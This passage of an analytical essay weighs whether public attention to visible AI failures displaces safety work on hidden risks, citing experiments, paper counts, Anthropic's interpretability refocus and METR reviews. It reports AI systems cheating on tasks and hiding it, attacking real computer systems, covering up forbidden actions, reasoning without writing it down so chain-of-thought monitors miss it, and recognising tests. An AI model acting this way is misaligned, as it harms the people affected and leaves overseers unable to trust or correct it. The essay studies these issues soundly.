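Dai attributes the main counterargument to Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF. Solving a less legible problem, such as controlling systems much more capable than their supervisors, may first require solving more legible ones, such as controlling the systems that exist now. People who work on current models could then gain knowledge and skills they need later. In the invented example, this cuts the exposure to a year and a half even though the release comes sooner. Dai questions how much the less legible problem depends on the more legible ones and how promising existing methods for controlling the more capable systems are. He also asks whether working on even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable.

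Some evidence supports Christiano's side. Anthropic traced the UK cybersecurity incident back to training tasks that rewarded cheating, and a model that learns to cheat on tasks might also learn to hide it. By studying a failure that outsiders had noticed, the company better understood a cause that outsiders could not have observed.

Work on a visible failure can also make a hidden one worse, and critics of RLHF often cite this problem. Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval barely changed how often models were right, but made their wrong answers more convincing. The same could happen with misbehaviour. If a company trains a model to stop announcing bad intentions, but the training doesn't change what the model does, testers lose a warning sign.

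Success with current models might also make people complacent, although it doesn't have to. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Company leaders and politicians may find the same models more reassuring.

Dai's argument also deserves some suspicion because it claims that a direct improvement is bad on the grounds that other people will respond to it badly, which one could say about almost any safety measure. The natural remedy is to make the improvement and also address the bad response, here a premature release. Dai's calculation considers only the largest catastrophes, so it leaves out benefits such as better chatbot responses to suicidal teenagers, which are worth having whatever their effect on release dates.

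### Share, amount and time

Dai's argument concerns how much time remains, while displacement concerns how much effort goes into a risk. If a company's safety staff grows from 100 to 200 after a scandal and the number working on less legible risks rises from 40 to 60, their share of the staff falls from 40% to 30%, but the work they do increases by half. Attention to the scandal has displaced work only if more than 60 people would have worked on those risks without that attention.

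The release date also matters. If a company has 40 people working on less legible risks for the four years before release, it puts in 160 person-years. A team of 60 would put in 180 over three years, but only 120 over two. A company can therefore assign more people to a problem and get less work done on it before release. Person-years are a crude measure, since ten people can't always do in one year what one person does in ten. This makes it harder to make up for lost time with extra staff.

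### Does worry about one risk crowd out another?

The best-known dispute about distraction concerns the opposite effect. In 2023, after prominent researchers and executives warned that AI could cause human extinction, many critics complained that such warnings drew attention away from harms already happening. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial with the message "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK's House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers.

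Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this complaint in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second had 1,500 each from the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant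 they would be.

The table shows how existential-risk headlines changed the ratings compared with reading nothing. The p-values are adjusted because each study tested many hypotheses.

| Rating (scale) | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
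| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one result suggests distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would have less impact, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The third study did not replicate this. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect in that study between about −0.2 and +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as the earlier one. Half the participants in the second study were British, so a difference between countries could explain the discrepancy, but chance seems at least as likely.

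In the third study, participants in every group rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. This is a fair reading of mixed results, though their title makes a slightly stronger claim.

The experiments are only indirect evidence on whether visible failures displace work on less legible risks. They tested whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms, and talk of present harms may not have the same effect on concern about extinction. Reading about extinction may make people more worried about AI in general, while reading about a silly error may persuade them that AI is too incompetent to be dangerous. The researchers showed one group only immediate harms, and their data are public, so somebody could test this. But the test would measure only what people worry about, and a company's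 staffing depends on much more than public worry.

Events after the 2023 warnings also give little support to the complaint. The Biden administration's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. The UK's AI safety summit that November is a partial exception, because three of its four discussions of risk were mainly about catastrophic dangers. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, later said it had been wrong about both individual opinions and advocacy groups.

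The idea behind this dispute is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so more worry about one danger leaves less for others. Psychologists call this the finite pool of worry. The psychologist Elke Weber helped to popularise the idea in research on climate change, and she and other researchers tested it on a large scale during the covid-19 pandemic. As people gave more attention to the virus, they gave less to climate change, but they did not worry about climate change less.

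Safety effort is more like attention than worry, because an engineer who spends a week working on a model's flattery can't spend that week on its hidden misbehaviour. Over a year, though, a company can hire more engineers, and a scandal may persuade it to do so.

### What companies publish

The broadest data on effort come from research papers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then had the model sort them into eight categories. They credited each institution with its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted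 as half a paper for OpenAI.

Company research increasingly focused on alignment and pre-release testing. Companies gave less attention to problems in deployed systems, and universities came to do most of the work on bias. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with a set of high-stakes topics, some of which appear below.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
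| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Behaviour, including flattery, persuasion, addiction and cheating for rewards | 16 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Companies published about 24 papers on accuracy out of more than 1,500 on generative AI, while publishing more and more on alignment. This is evidence against the simple claim that public attention pulled company research towards visible errors, since hallucinations would then be expected to have become a major subject. The table also offers slight support for the claim. Universities published more than twice as many papers overall, but companies came closest to matching them on accuracy.

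Strauss and colleagues' categories don't cleanly separate visible failures from less legible risks. Their alignment category covers research on deception and power-seeking, but also work on making models helpful and harmless, which includes a lot of training against visible faults. A paper on how to make a chatbot follow instructions therefore falls in the same category as one on a model that hides its goals. The researchers also searched for addiction and flattery only in titles and abstracts, not in full texts.

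Papers are also an imperfect measure of effort. A company can assign a hundred engineers to hallucinations and publish nothing because the fixes are trade secrets or wouldn't teach anyone much. Google DeepMind may have published less for competitive reasons. The count also ends a month before the sycophantic GPT-4o update and more than a year before the incidents of 2026, so it can't show how companies responded to either.

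Strauss and colleagues blame the pattern on commercial incentives and on a philosophy among researchers that gives priority to unlikely but catastrophic outcomes. Their counts don't test either explanation. If the second is right, though, the beliefs that shaped company research came mostly from specialists and pushed it towards less legible risks.

### Newer signs of where effort goes

More recent figures are less complete. On 1 December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 50 posts from its alignment team, 39 from the team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, 35 from interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and 30 from the team that studies effects on society. This is a crude count because posts range from short notes to major studies, but it suggests that the company's research hasn't narrowed to fixing embarrassing errors. *Reverse engineering*, part of an online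 review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on taking models apart to understand them. That is far fewer than the number who build AI products, but there are no matching figures for earlier years to show whether it has risen or fallen.

Anthropic has also done more research on deployed systems since the paper count ended. Its *Societal Impacts* page describes a study in which nearly 81,000 users explained what they want from AI and what they fear about it, and a dataset meant to help outside researchers study how people use Claude. So a company can expand its work on everyday use and on hidden faults at the same time.

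Anthropic's formal risk assessments have also moved towards less legible risks. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) said that the company's scaling policy had so far taken effect mainly for serious misuse by humans. The company prepared the report, which covers misalignment, as practice for obligations that might come later. By August 2026, misalignment was the first threat in Anthropic's full risk report and took up more than 65 pages, even though public complaints about chatbots were common during those ten months.

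### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed course

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced a change that looks more like displacement. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts produce behaviour. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

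Incidents that became public were one reason interpretability researchers turned to explaining model failures. Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone needed to find out why and tell the public. Investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and interpretability researchers are well placed to help.

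Another of the team's reasons was that monitors may need to inspect a model's internal activity directly. Companies often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before an answer, but Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team also considered tractability. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text works well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it, though not yet well enough to rely on them as a main defence.

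Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, before the incidents of 2026. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where researchers can measure progress. This timing makes it less likely that the public incidents were the main cause of the change at Anthropic, though they may still have brought it forward or affected which projects the team chose.

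Some work on less legible risks also has commercial value. Amodei has argued that companies can't use AI in many financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour, and that better interpretability would help. Research that lets a bank trust a model can therefore attract money without public pressure. Laws such as SB 53 give companies another reason to do this work, because they require plans for catastrophic risks regardless of what users complain about.

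It is debatable whether the change at Anthropic took effort away from less legible risks. A monitor that detects misbehaviour a model doesn't put into words addresses one of the least visible kinds of failure. The team has cut back its attempt to understand models completely, and complete understanding might be the only reliable way to check a much more capable model. If so, the harm from cutting back will appear years from now, and its size is hard to estimate from today's incident reports. But if complete understanding was never achievable, the team has lost very little.

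### What outsiders can check

Counts of staff and papers don't measure whether the work succeeds. The public depends on the company, and on any outside reviewers it gives access to, when judging claims about misalignment.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's claims several times. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the main reason for thinking the risk is low could stop applying as models improve, even if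 the amount of safety work stays the same.

The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't remove anything. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outsider who read only the published report would have thought too highly of the monitoring.

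Reviews of another risk, that AI could dangerously speed up research by automating it, had similar results. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, with much more access to internal data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

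These difficulties give companies a reason to favour visible failures regardless of what the public believes. A team that reduces hallucinations can show its managers a falling error rate, but a team working on models that recognise when they are being tested has no comparable figure, because a better score may not mean a safer model. Managers who reward measurable progress will tend to move people to work on hallucinations, even if they consider test recognition more important.
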